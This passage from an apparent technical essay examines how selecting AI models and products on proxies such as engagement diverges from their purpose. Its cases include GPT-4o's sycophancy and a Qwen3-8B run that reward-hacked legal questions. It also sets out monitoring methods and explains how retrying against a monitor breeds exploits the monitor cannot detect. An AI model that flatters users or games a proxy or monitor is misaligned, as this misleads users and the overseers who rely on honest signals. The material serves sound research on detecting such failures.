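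The problem therefore began at least a month before the release that made it famous, and possibly earlier, since the first emails also date from March. The New York Times counted almost fifty people who went through a mental health crisis while they were talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine had to go to hospital. We can't tell from this count how many of the crises the chatbot caused, or which version was involved in each.

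OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, it also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. OpenAI didn't specify in either account how much sycophancy would stop a launch. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

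OpenAI kept its commercial proxy. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for. It said it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. If a developer removes an exploit but keeps the measure that favoured it, selection is likely to favour similar behaviour in the next round of candidates.

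Some users also wanted the old model back. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). Those users would have chosen the more sycophantic model in a survey, so preference surveys are not always a good reference measure either.

### Chatbot replies chosen by predicted engagement

Chai Research, which runs an app for conversation with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, openly selected for engagement, whereas OpenAI did not set out to make a model that people would find hard to leave. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the app used a reward model to choose each reply from four candidates, a method called best-of-n sampling. Chai trained the reward model on the app's own logs, without human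 annotators.

They compared three ways of labelling a reply in these logs as good: the user continued the conversation, the user did not press the button for a different reply, or both conditions held. Four groups of new users used the app for 30 days, one of them without a reward model. The table gives the changes relative to that group.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users returning on day 30 |
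|---|---|---|---|
| User carries on | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Selection for longer conversations lengthened them most but did least for retention. The retention figures have errors of about 4.5 points each, so the difference between the top two rows is about twice its uncertainty. In the abstract, Irvine and colleagues write that making conversations up to 70% longer improved retention by more than 30%. But in the test that produced the 30%, conversations were only 16.8% longer. The paper is also unfinished, with an "X" in place of some results.

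Stronger selection kept raising the proxy, conversation length. Choosing from eight candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and choosing from 16 instead of four lengthened them by 13.6%. If scores are normally distributed, the expected highest score rises by 0.39 standard deviations from four to eight candidates and by 0.74 from four to 16, so the gains in length were almost proportional to the increase in selection pressure. The company stayed at four because more candidates cost more and slow the app. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, so the proxy also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes.

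No column in the table measures whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues regard engagement and entertainment as the purpose of a social chatbot, and by that standard the method worked. If the purpose includes users' wellbeing, the experiment can't show whether engagement diverged from it, because nobody asked users about mood, loneliness or regret. The closest measure of users' opinions was a star rating for single replies, and 84% of the ratings were already the maximum. A reward model trained to predict the maximum rating barely changed conversation length (+1.2%, with an error of 2.5 percentage points).

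Data from Microsoft's older chatbot Zo also cast doubt on conversation length as a proxy. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, while those with the most sessions had shorter ones. This is a correlation across users, so it does not establish that lengthening a given user's sessions would make that user return less often.

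### What ranking shows people and what they say they want

Social media companies have selected on engagement for longer, though they select posts rather than models. In 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) included a measure independent of engagement, which Chai's experiment lacked.

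The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

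The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) of that list's ratings. They also expressed more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD), and they worsened readers' opinion of the other side (−0.17 SD). The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because they assumed that good moods bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

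Readers rated the ranked tweets as slightly more welcome overall than tweets in date order (0.06 SD), but rated the ranked political tweets as less welcome (−0.18 SD). Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranking increased the proxy, time spent on the platform. A monitor that averaged readers' ratings over all tweets would have missed the decline for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. This list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But most of the improvement came from dropping tweets that came from political opponents or attacked the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Selecting on stated preference therefore has its own side effects. The pool was also small, and the engagement ranking had already picked half of it.

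The survey covers only one moment, so it can't be used to measure how fast the divergence happens. It may also understate the total effect, because people who post learn which posts do well and write more of them, and the chronological list then fills with similar posts. But the effect on readers may fade. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents.

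### A search engine that earned more by getting worse

In an unusually clear case of divergence, a fault in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the advertisements looked better next to bad results. Bing's executives had made query share and revenue per search their main long-term goals, so a team that selected on those two figures would have kept the fault.

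To find out why the proxy had misled them, Kohavi and colleagues split it into factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

In an A/B test, the experimenter fixes the number of users. Queries per session should usually fall when search improves, because people find their answer sooner, although a fall can also mean that they gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise when people are satisfied and return.

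Suppose a user makes ten visits a month and two queries per visit, for a total of 20 queries. Bad results raise queries per visit to 2.3, while visits fall to 9.7 in the first month, so the total rises almost 12% to 22.3. If visits fall to 8.5 over the following months, the total drops below 20. The total was a misleading proxy for the long run from the beginning, but the only early sign was the small drop in visits. Small changes are hard to confirm, because for several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment longer did not narrow the confidence interval.

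Bing later weighed revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*. It also had an alert for revenue that looked too good to be true.

Sessions per user may be a less safe measure for a chatbot than for a search engine. Kohavi and colleagues recommended it because satisfied searchers come back, but users were also more likely to return daily to GPT-4o's HH version than to the alternatives. People want to finish with a search engine, but they may return to a flattering chatbot because they have come to depend on it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish whether heavy use caused these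 outcomes, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but it does make frequent return an ambiguous sign of whether a chatbot is good for its users.

### How Google measured learned blindness to advertisements

Google directly measured a slow change like the hypothetical fall in visits above. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. An ordinary A/B test of a higher ad load records the extra clicks immediately but ends before most of this learning happens.

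Running the test for longer isn't enough. The direct effect of the extra advertisements shifts with the seasons and with other changes to the system, and these shifts can hide the learning, which is much smaller. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solved this with a common test period:

1. Two groups of browsers, identified by cookies, first get the same system, to check that they behave alike.
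2. For about three months, one group gets the changed system and the other keeps the old one.
3. Both groups then get the same system again.

In the last period the two groups see advertisements under identical rules, so any difference in their clicking comes from what they experienced before.

This gives a result only after the treatment has ended. To get earlier results, the researchers also gave the changed system, for one day only, to a group drawn afresh each day from users who otherwise had the old system. On any day, this group and the long-running group both see the changed system, but only the long-running group has had time to learn, so comparing them shows the learning while it is happening. In ten such experiments, users' willingness to click approached a new level along roughly exponential curves, and a single rate fitted all ten. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) used a similar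 design in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*.

As an invented example, suppose that showing more advertisements raises clicks by 10% immediately, but users' willingness to click falls towards a level 15% lower with a time constant of 60 days. After two weeks, clicks are still up by 6.6%, so a company that decides then adopts the change. The gain disappears around day 56, and in the long run clicks are 6.5% below the starting level.

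In response to its measurements, Google changed its auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited. According to the accompanying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), users' learning depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked.

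Other platforms may lose less by showing many advertisements. In Stalinski's field experiment on social media, hiding 82% of the advertisements raised time on the platform by only 6%. The two results concern different behaviour, since people can keep using a site while ignoring its advertisements. Comparing clicks in the common test period also misses the loss from people who have stopped using the service altogether.

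### Holdout groups and surrogate measures

Each Google study tested a single change for about three months, but companies adopt changes much more often than once every three months. Kohavi and colleagues cite an estimate that Google ran about 12,000 randomised experiments in 2009 and that about 10% led to changes, or more than three a day. If each of 1,200 changes lowered user satisfaction by 0.01%, no single test would detect the loss, but satisfaction would be about 11% lower after a year.

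A *long-term holdout group* measures the combined effect of many changes. The company withholds all new changes from a small random group of users for months or years and compares them with everyone else. Facebook keeps such a group to measure the combined effect of its experiments, and Collis used it for a nine-year study of advertising in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. A holdout can show that the product as a whole has got worse, but not which changes were responsible. To detect divergence from the product's purpose, the company must also measure something other than the proxy in both groups. For a chatbot, a holdout would mean serving an old model to some users long after its replacement.

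Companies can seldom wait years for results, so they try to predict long-term effects from short-term data. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a *surrogate index*, which combines short-term measures, such as clicks and visits in the first two weeks, to predict the outcome that matters, such as whether the user still uses the product after a year.

1. In older data that contain both, a statistician estimates h(S), the average Y among users with a given S.
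2. In a new experiment, the statistician computes h(S) for every user after two weeks.
3. The difference in the average of h(S) between the treated users and the others is the estimated long-term effect.

The estimate is right if the treatment makes no further difference to the long-term outcome Y among users with the same short-term measures S, and if the relation h is the same in the new experiment as in the old data.

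Bing's fault shows how this can fail. In ordinary records, people who make many queries may well be loyal users, so an index built on queries would predict more loyalty when queries rise. But the fault raised queries by frustrating people with bad results, which gave them more reason to leave than users who made the same number of queries and got good results.

Chai's figures show a similar failure. Selecting for continued conversation produced longer conversations and fewer regenerated replies than selecting against regeneration, but only half the gain in retention. Any index that rewards both short-term results would therefore have ranked it higher despite the smaller gain. Adding measures to S can help, provided someone identifies the ones that capture how the harm occurs.

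Selecting on the index makes the assumption less safe. It may hold well enough for a typical change but fail for the winners of thousands of tests, because the winners include changes that raise the index in ways unrelated to the outcome. Google's researchers fitted their predictive model to the results of long experiments instead of to differences between users. The experiments are better evidence because they measure what happened when the company intervened. But each three-month study provides only one data point, and the effects of page layout changes were much harder to predict than those of changes in ad quality.

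### Missing comparisons and unseen failures

Members of a holdout group get no changes at all, rather than randomly chosen ones, so comparing against them doesn't isolate the effect of selection. To learn how much of GPT-4o's sycophancy came from choosing HH, OpenAI would have had to measure sycophancy in HH and the other finalists. If all of them were equally sycophantic, the sycophancy came from the training recipe and the A/B test didn't add to it. Choosing the best of a handful is fairly weak selection (the best of five candidates scores about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, on average), so training on user ratings may well have contributed more. Twitter's chronological list is closer to an unselected baseline, but the ranking still affects it by influencing which accounts people follow.

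Most of the numbers come from the companies themselves, usually as percentage changes. Chai gives relative gains in retention but not the share of users who stayed, so a 30% gain could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 40% to 52%. Google reports that showing fewer advertisements was good for business but doesn't give the amounts.

As with evolutionary searches, outsiders hear mainly about the failures, so these cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The two GPT-4o updates suggest that blatant failures are more likely to be noticed than mild ones. HH's flattery was so absurd that users mocked it, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. GG's flattery was milder, and OpenAI restored GG to fix the problem.

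## Monitors that compare the proxy with an independent measure

The simplest way to detect divergence is to measure the purpose separately at regular intervals and compare the result with the proxy. For example, experts could grade a sample of answers every tenth generation. Control scores in molecule design, holdout groups in deployed products and the rank tests that traders run on backtests all work this way. A developer has to choose a statistic, an alarm threshold and a number of answers to grade. For each choice, the options that give earlier warning also bring more false alarms or higher costs.

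### The gap and the correlation

An alarm that goes off when the gap between proxy and reference exceeds a fixed size will eventually flag almost any search, because in the regressional case the gap widens even as the models get better at the intended purpose. A better statistic is the change in the reference measure divided by the change in the proxy since the last check. This ratio stays positive in the regressional case. It falls to zero if the reference measure stops improving while the proxy rises, and below zero if the reference measure gets worse.

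This statistic is noisy because it depends on a difference between two measurements. If a model gets about 70% of answers right and experts grade 400 answers at each check, the change between checks has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Using the same 400 questions each time reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points if the old and new models differ in correctness on only 10% of them.

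Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends having each new model answer the same fixed set of tasks. Regrading old answers would be pointless, since the correlation between the proxy and the grades stays the same if neither changes. Jarmak also advises choosing the statistic before looking at the results, because an analyst who tries several can usually find one that looks stable. A real change in the statistic may mean that the models have found an exploit, but the graders may also have become stricter or the logging may have lost data.

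Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried two statistics on a training run that failed. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving an answer. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, and the model's responses had grown to the length limit, which may have cut the answer off.

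Sahoo and Shenk's first statistic is the rolling correlation, over the latest 128 answers, between the proxy and a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The correlation hovered around zero during training and ended at −0.020. With 128 answers, a correlation of zero has a standard error of about 0.09, so the final value is indistinguishable from zero. The statistic shows that the proxy was unrelated to correctness, but because it stayed near zero throughout, it can't show when the damage began. Sahoo and Shenk expect a healthy run to have a correlation near 1, which is too strict, since selection on a proxy with a correlation of 0.3 can still improve the true reward.

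The second statistic, the *regret gap*, is

(rise in proxy) − α × (rise in true reward)

where both rises are measured from the start. The constant α converts true reward into proxy units. Sahoo and Shenk estimated it from the first tenth of training, on the assumption that the two scores still moved together then. The regret gap trended upward, reached values near 2 and ended at 1.097.

The assumption looks doubtful. On 84 held-out questions, accuracy was 50.0% at step 15, 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45, all within the first tenth of the run. If the true reward also fell while the proxy rose during this period, α would be negative, and later losses in true reward would shrink the regret gap. A developer can avoid this by estimating α from models that someone has already checked.

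The choice of true reward also hid most of the damage. Before training, the model answered 50% of questions correctly and 40% wrongly, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it answered about 7% correctly and 4% wrongly, for an average of 0.03. The true reward fell so little because the model had been guessing at the start, and not answering scores about as well as guessing. The share of questions answered fell from 90% to 11%, which would have been a much clearer signal.

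A monitor that shares its inputs with the proxy can't serve as an independent check. Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect answers that merely look lawyerly, but built it from the same three features as the proxy. This score rose with the proxy until nearly every answer was close to the maximum, and it no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Covariance across a population

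A developer can grade every member of a population and check whether the members that leave the most copies have better or worse grades. This relationship is the covariance term of the Price equation. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) explains that this term captures the whole effect of selection on the average grade, even when the selection rule is nonlinear.

Suppose five prompts have accuracies of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and leave 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 copies. The prompts average 50%, but exact copies would average 42%, so the covariance between accuracy and number of copies is −8 points. If the language model that rewrites the prompts also improves each copy by 10 points, the next generation averages 52%. A developer who watches only the average sees an improvement, but the negative covariance is an early sign that the average will start to fall, by up to 8 points per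 generation, once the rewriter runs out of easy improvements.

The lead time depends on how long the rewriting hides the harm. With exact copying, nothing hides it, so the average falls in the next generation.

The covariance with the reference measure should be calculated from the number of copies made of each model, not from its proxy score. In a batch of 100 models, the proxy may agree well with the reference measure for 99 of them, while the other model gets the highest score through an exploit. The covariance of proxy and reference can then be positive, but if only the top scorer is copied, the next generation consists entirely of copies of the model that used the exploit.

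Grading every member also gives the population average, with no separate grading needed. With 100 members and 100 graded answers each, at around 50% accuracy, the average has a standard error of 0.5 points. If the top half reproduces, the estimated effect of selection has the same standard error. That estimate is more precise if all members answer the same questions, because a hard batch then lowers everyone's score.

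### Neutral controls and lineage counts

A neutral control shows how much of a change is due to copying. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, accuracy rose even in the control, so a market in which accuracy stayed level would probably have been selecting against it.

Developers can also count how many of the founding lines survive, using only a record of which model was copied from which. On average, 1.3 of the 20 founding lines survived in the market that charged for tokens, 5.1 in the market that fined errors and 6.7 in the neutral control. The leading line made up 47% of the final population in the market that fined errors.

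Comparing 5.1 with 6.7 understates selection in that market, because the control had about two and a half times as many replacements. A neutral population with the same number of replacements as the market would keep about ten founding lines, according to a standard branching-process approximation.

Research on artificial life offers better-matched controls. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) records every birth and death in a simulated ecology, then repeats that schedule in a paired run without natural selection, so both runs have the same population size and turnover. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* uses such a "shadow" population to set a threshold. In its simulated ecology, the distributions of species activity with and without selection were nearly equal between 10 and 50 individuals, so only values above 50 counted as evidence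 of adaptation. A developer could likewise run a neutral control several times, measure how large the leading line grows by chance, and set the alarm above that size.

A fast-growing lineage may be better than the others or just lucky. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) finds, in an idealised model of selection on a noisy score, that past a certain point, stronger selection favours the luckiest individuals and slows adaptation. An alarm from lineage counts is therefore best used to decide which members to grade next.

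Very strong selection may leave too little time to respond to an alarm. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a population with 100 places in which models that use less compute leave more offspring. A mutant that had destroyed its own genes barely trained its model and so used very little compute. It was chosen as the parent in 99 of the 100 draws in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. The draws would have triggered any lineage alarm, but someone would have had to act on it before the next generation to save the population.

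### Stopping after two falls

A monitor also needs a rule for when to act. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose one in *EvalStop* for companies that train many customers' models on shared hardware. The rule is to stop a run when its held-out score has fallen twice in a row and keep the best saved version. They tested it in a simulator in which 80% of the jobs were reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 60% of those jobs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the other 40%, it kept rising apart from noise.

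| Rule | Share of stopped runs that were over-optimising (precision) | Share of over-optimising runs stopped (recall) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in held-out score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every such run at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The rule based on training loss is nearly useless here because it has no better precision than stopping every reinforcement-learning run. In the simulator, the loss levels off at about the same point in both kinds of run.

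The false-alarm rates need a correction. The rule that stops every reinforcement-learning run has a false-alarm rate of 64.5%, although it stops all the healthy reinforcement-learning runs. The count of healthy runs must therefore include other kinds of training, which this rule never stops. If we count only healthy reinforcement-learning runs, the two-fall rule's false-alarm rate is about 2.3%, which is still low.

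The rule can fire only after the held-out score peaks, so if the peak counts as the onset, the rule has no lead time and only limits the damage. It also becomes less accurate as noise in the held-out score increases. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, on a score that declines by 0.10 to 0.30 after its peak, recall was 88.9% and the false-alarm rate was 7.2%. At 0.12, recall was 69.6% and the false-alarm rate was 14.0%.

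These results depend heavily on how the simulator defines a healthy run. When a score is rising, two falls in a row are unlikely. But real runs often level off once the model has learned what it can, and then only noise determines the order of the readings. Three readings can come in six equally likely orders, one of which is a steady decline, so any three have a one in six chance of triggering the rule. Of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten readings, 822,041 contain no two successive falls, so the rule would stop about 77% of flat runs of that length.

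The table sets this calculation beside the computing time that the rule saved in the simulator.

| Interval between readings | Planned computing time saved | Readings per run | Chance of stopping a flat run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the run | 24.1% | 20 | 97% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 10 | 77% |
| 15% (default) | 9.9% | 6 | 52% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 5 | 42% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 3 | 17% |

Savings shrink as readings become rarer because the rule needs two falls after the peak. With readings at 30%, 60% and 90%, a run that peaks at 65% shows only one fall by the last reading. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent evaluation can save more resources than it uses. But frequent readings make a false alarm almost certain in runs that level off.

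How much such an alarm matters depends on the proxy. If the proxy is still rising while the held-out score is flat, the two have diverged and stopping is right. If both are flat, they haven't diverged, and the developer loses little by stopping but may waste days searching for an exploit. Slow improvement is harder to handle because the rule can end runs that are getting better. If the held-out score rises with each reading by half the standard deviation of its noise, the rule still fires on about 6% of triples of readings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their curves are idealised and say that the main missing evidence is tests on real training records.

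### Tests that add up evidence

The two-fall rule uses only the direction of the last two changes. A drop of 20 points counts the same as a drop of 0.1, and a single small rise resets the count. Cumulative-sum tests, which engineers developed for industrial quality control, use the size of each reading and accumulate evidence across readings. Zhang and colleagues considered these tests but preferred a rule that platform operators could easily interpret.

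Suppose a healthy model gets at least 70% of answers right, and the developer wants to detect a drop to about 60%. After each batch of 100 graded answers, of which k are right, the test computes how much more probable this result is at 60% than at 70%:

L = (0.6/0.7)^k × (0.4/0.3)^(100 − k)

It then updates a running total M, which starts at zero. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe two classical versions:

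- Cumulative sum: new M = L × max(old M, 1)
- Shiryaev–Roberts: new M = L × (old M + 1)

The first is named after its logarithm, a sum that restarts whenever it drops below zero. Both versions raise an alarm when M reaches a threshold, here 100.

| Batch | Right answers | L | Cumulative sum | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 62 | 3.95 | 3.95 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 66 | 0.68 | 2.67 | 3.54 |
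| 4 | 61 | 6.15 | 16.4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 63 | 2.54 | 41.7 | 73.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 9.57 | 399 | 713 |

In the fourth batch, for example, 61 right answers are 6.15 times as probable at 60% as at 70%. The cumulative sum becomes 6.15 × 2.67 = 16.4, and the Shiryaev–Roberts total becomes 6.15 × (3.54 + 1) = 27.9. Both versions raise the alarm at the sixth batch. The two-fall rule never raises one on this series, because the score alternates between falls and small recoveries as it declines.

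While the model is healthy, L averages at most 1, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least as many batches as the threshold, here 100. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that, for totals of the Shiryaev–Roberts kind, the probability of a false alarm within the first m readings is at most m divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 100, the probability over ten readings is at most 10%, compared with 77% for the two-fall rule on a flat score. A threshold of 200 lowers the limit to 5% but makes the alarm slower.

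Tests with such guarantees are called *anytime-valid* because the developer can check the result after every reading without invalidating it. With an ordinary significance test, the total risk of a false alarm keeps growing if the developer repeats the test at the 5% level after each new batch and stops at the first significant result.

Shin and colleagues extend the method to scores whose distribution is unknown. L can be any non-negative quantity whose expected value, given the earlier readings, is at most 1 until something changes. The readings don't have to be independent or identically distributed. They used the method to look for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

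A developer still has to specify what counts as healthy. The test above is designed for a drop to 60%. A drop to 67% would lower M on average, so it might go unnoticed for a long time. Shin and colleagues deal with this by averaging several tests, each designed for a different size of change. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes other methods for when the starting level is also unknown, which can detect a change from any level to any other. To catch a stall as well as a fall, a developer could define a healthy run as one that gains at least a stated amount per generation.

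The guarantee also requires fresh questions, or a baseline measured on the same questions. If a healthy model happens to score only 64% on one set of 100 questions, repeating that set ten times would trigger an alarm without any new evidence.

### The cost of seeing an exploit early

Average scores are a poor way to find a rare exploit. An exploit that cuts the chance of a good answer from 70% to zero lowers the average by only 0.7 percentage points at a prevalence of 1%. Detecting a drop that small with 95% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm takes about 46,000 graded answers. Looking for a single instance of the exploit takes far fewer, provided that the grader can recognise one.

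Epidemiologists face the same problem with new virus variants. Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*, give the number of samples needed to see at least one case with probability p when the variant's prevalence is v:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − v)

For a 95% probability, this gives 299 samples at a prevalence of 1% and 29 at 10%. Population size doesn't affect these numbers as long as the sample is a small part of the population. *Geospatial and demographic patterns of SARS-CoV-2 spread in Massachusetts* describes a US target of sequencing at least 5% of confirmed cases to find new lineages while they were at or below 1%. The target became hard to interpret when people switched to home tests, because fewer infections were recorded as confirmed cases.

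Finding an exploit at 1% instead of 10% therefore takes about ten times as many samples. The odds of the exploit grow by a factor of 11 between 1% and 10%, so finding it at 1% gives about 3.5 generations of extra warning if the odds double every generation, and about 25 if they grow by 10% per generation. Early detection is thus least valuable against the fastest exploits, although a developer who needs several generations to react has no alternative.

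Regular sampling changes the calculation because each generation is another chance to see a case of the exploit. The figures in the table are for an exploit that has been growing steadily from a much lower share.

| Growth in odds per generation | Samples per generation to see a case by 1% | By 10% | Generations gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 149 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 28 | 3 | 25 |

A slow exploit is easier to catch than the single-sample formula suggests, because it stays at a low share for many generations. A monitor that grades 28 answers per generation would probably find a slow exploit by the time it reached a 1% share, but might miss a fast one until its share was well above 1%.

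Wohl and colleagues also account for some variants being easier to detect than others. If graders recognise an exploit only half the time, a prevalence of 1% becomes an effective 0.5%, and the single check needs 598 samples. In one of their examples, by contrast, a variant that causes 2% of infections makes up 2.7% of usable samples because it produces more virus, so 109 samples are enough instead of 149.

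Developers can deliberately sample the highest scorers, where exploits should be more common because they raise the proxy score. If an exploit occurs in 1% of all answers and every case is in the top-scoring tenth, it occurs in 10% of that group. Sampling 29 answers from the group then gives about the same chance of finding at least one case as sampling 299 from the whole. The sample overstates how common the exploit is overall, but Wohl and colleagues show how to correct for this when the relative chance of detection is known.

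One flagged case is enough only if graders never mistake honest answers for exploits. If they wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, and 1% of all answers are exploits, about half of the flags are false. The developer then has to distinguish a flag rate of about 2% from the 1% expected without any exploits. This takes roughly 1,500 samples for the same 95% probability of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

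### When the reference measure takes part in selection

A monitor is useful only if somebody acts on it, but acting on it makes it part of the selection process. The two-fall rule does this mildly, by saving the version with the highest reading. If the true score stays constant over six readings, the highest reading exceeds it by an average of 1.27 standard deviations of the noise, so the developer needs a fresh measurement to know how good the saved version is.

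Retrying until the monitor raises no alarm is more serious. Jarmak describes this as best-of-n selection against the monitor, and points out that it works even if the model doesn't see the verdict. Suppose a monitor removes 90% of the members that carry a version of an exploit it can detect, but none of those that carry a version it can't. The ratio of undetectable to detectable versions then grows tenfold per generation, so the undetectable version goes from one in 1,000 exploits to half of them in three generations, while the number of alarms falls.

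Even a plain test set wears out when developers use its results to decide what to try next, because their later models depend on the accidents of that particular sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure called Thresholdout to slow this down. A developer has a training set that is open to unlimited use and a holdout set that only the procedure can read. For each new model:

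1. The procedure computes the model's average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

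The holdout set therefore reveals almost nothing as long as the training score is reliable. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of models a holdout set can check grows exponentially with its size, but the number of overfitted models among them can grow only with the square of its size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this quadratic limit as a weakness and proposes a procedure that returns only yes or no.

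Thresholdout's proven guarantee requires very large samples. For 1,000 models, errors below 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one overfitted model, the theorem requires about 1.7 million holdout examples. Testing each of the 1,000 models on its own fresh set would take about 530 examples per model, or 530,000 in total. By this calculation, Thresholdout needs fewer examples than separate fresh sets only beyond a few thousand models. A developer might use much less noise than the theorem requires, but would then lose the guarantee.

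A monitor that reveals only its alarms needs fewer reference examples than one that also reveals detailed scores. If it checks a search 50 times and the developer retires the monitor after the second alarm, there are at most 1,276 possible alarm histories, so the search can end in at most 1,276 models for given training data and random seeds. About 2,200 reference examples are then enough to measure the final model's accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, compared with about 740 for a model chosen without any monitoring. The developer gives up the detailed scores, which a search could overfit to.

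All of these guarantees concern sampling error, so they don't help if the graders reward the wrong thing. Detecting that requires another measure of the purpose, such as whether the work still holds up months later. Jarmak built a check that blocks the publication of results when an evaluator's scores stop predicting whether code changes survive for 30 days. Jarmak has not yet run it on live data.

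## Monitors that read behaviour, logs and internal signals

Expert grading is slow, and for some purposes nobody has a reference measure. A developer can instead look for exploits directly in a model's answers and code, in training logs, or in the network's internal activity. This can reveal a suspicious change in behaviour, but not how much usefulness the model has lost.

### An agent that searches training logs

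Wang and colleagues tested a log-reading agent on the six CHERRL runs in which a planted bias took hold. The agent receives each answer with its prompt, training step, grading criteria and total reward, but not the clean score and bonus that make up that total. It compares early answers with late ones, identifies a feature that may have spread, writes short programs to count that feature at different steps, and narrows down when the count began to rise.

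They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor that reads three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Each error in the table is the sum of the distances from the stated onsets over all runs in which the detector raised an alarm. The costs are averages over four of the runs.

| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed | Cost per run |
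|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 of 6 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 of 6 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 of 6 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 of 6 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 0 of 6 | $0.46 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 | 3 of 6 | $0.003 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees the reward | 300 | 3 of 6 | $0.003 |

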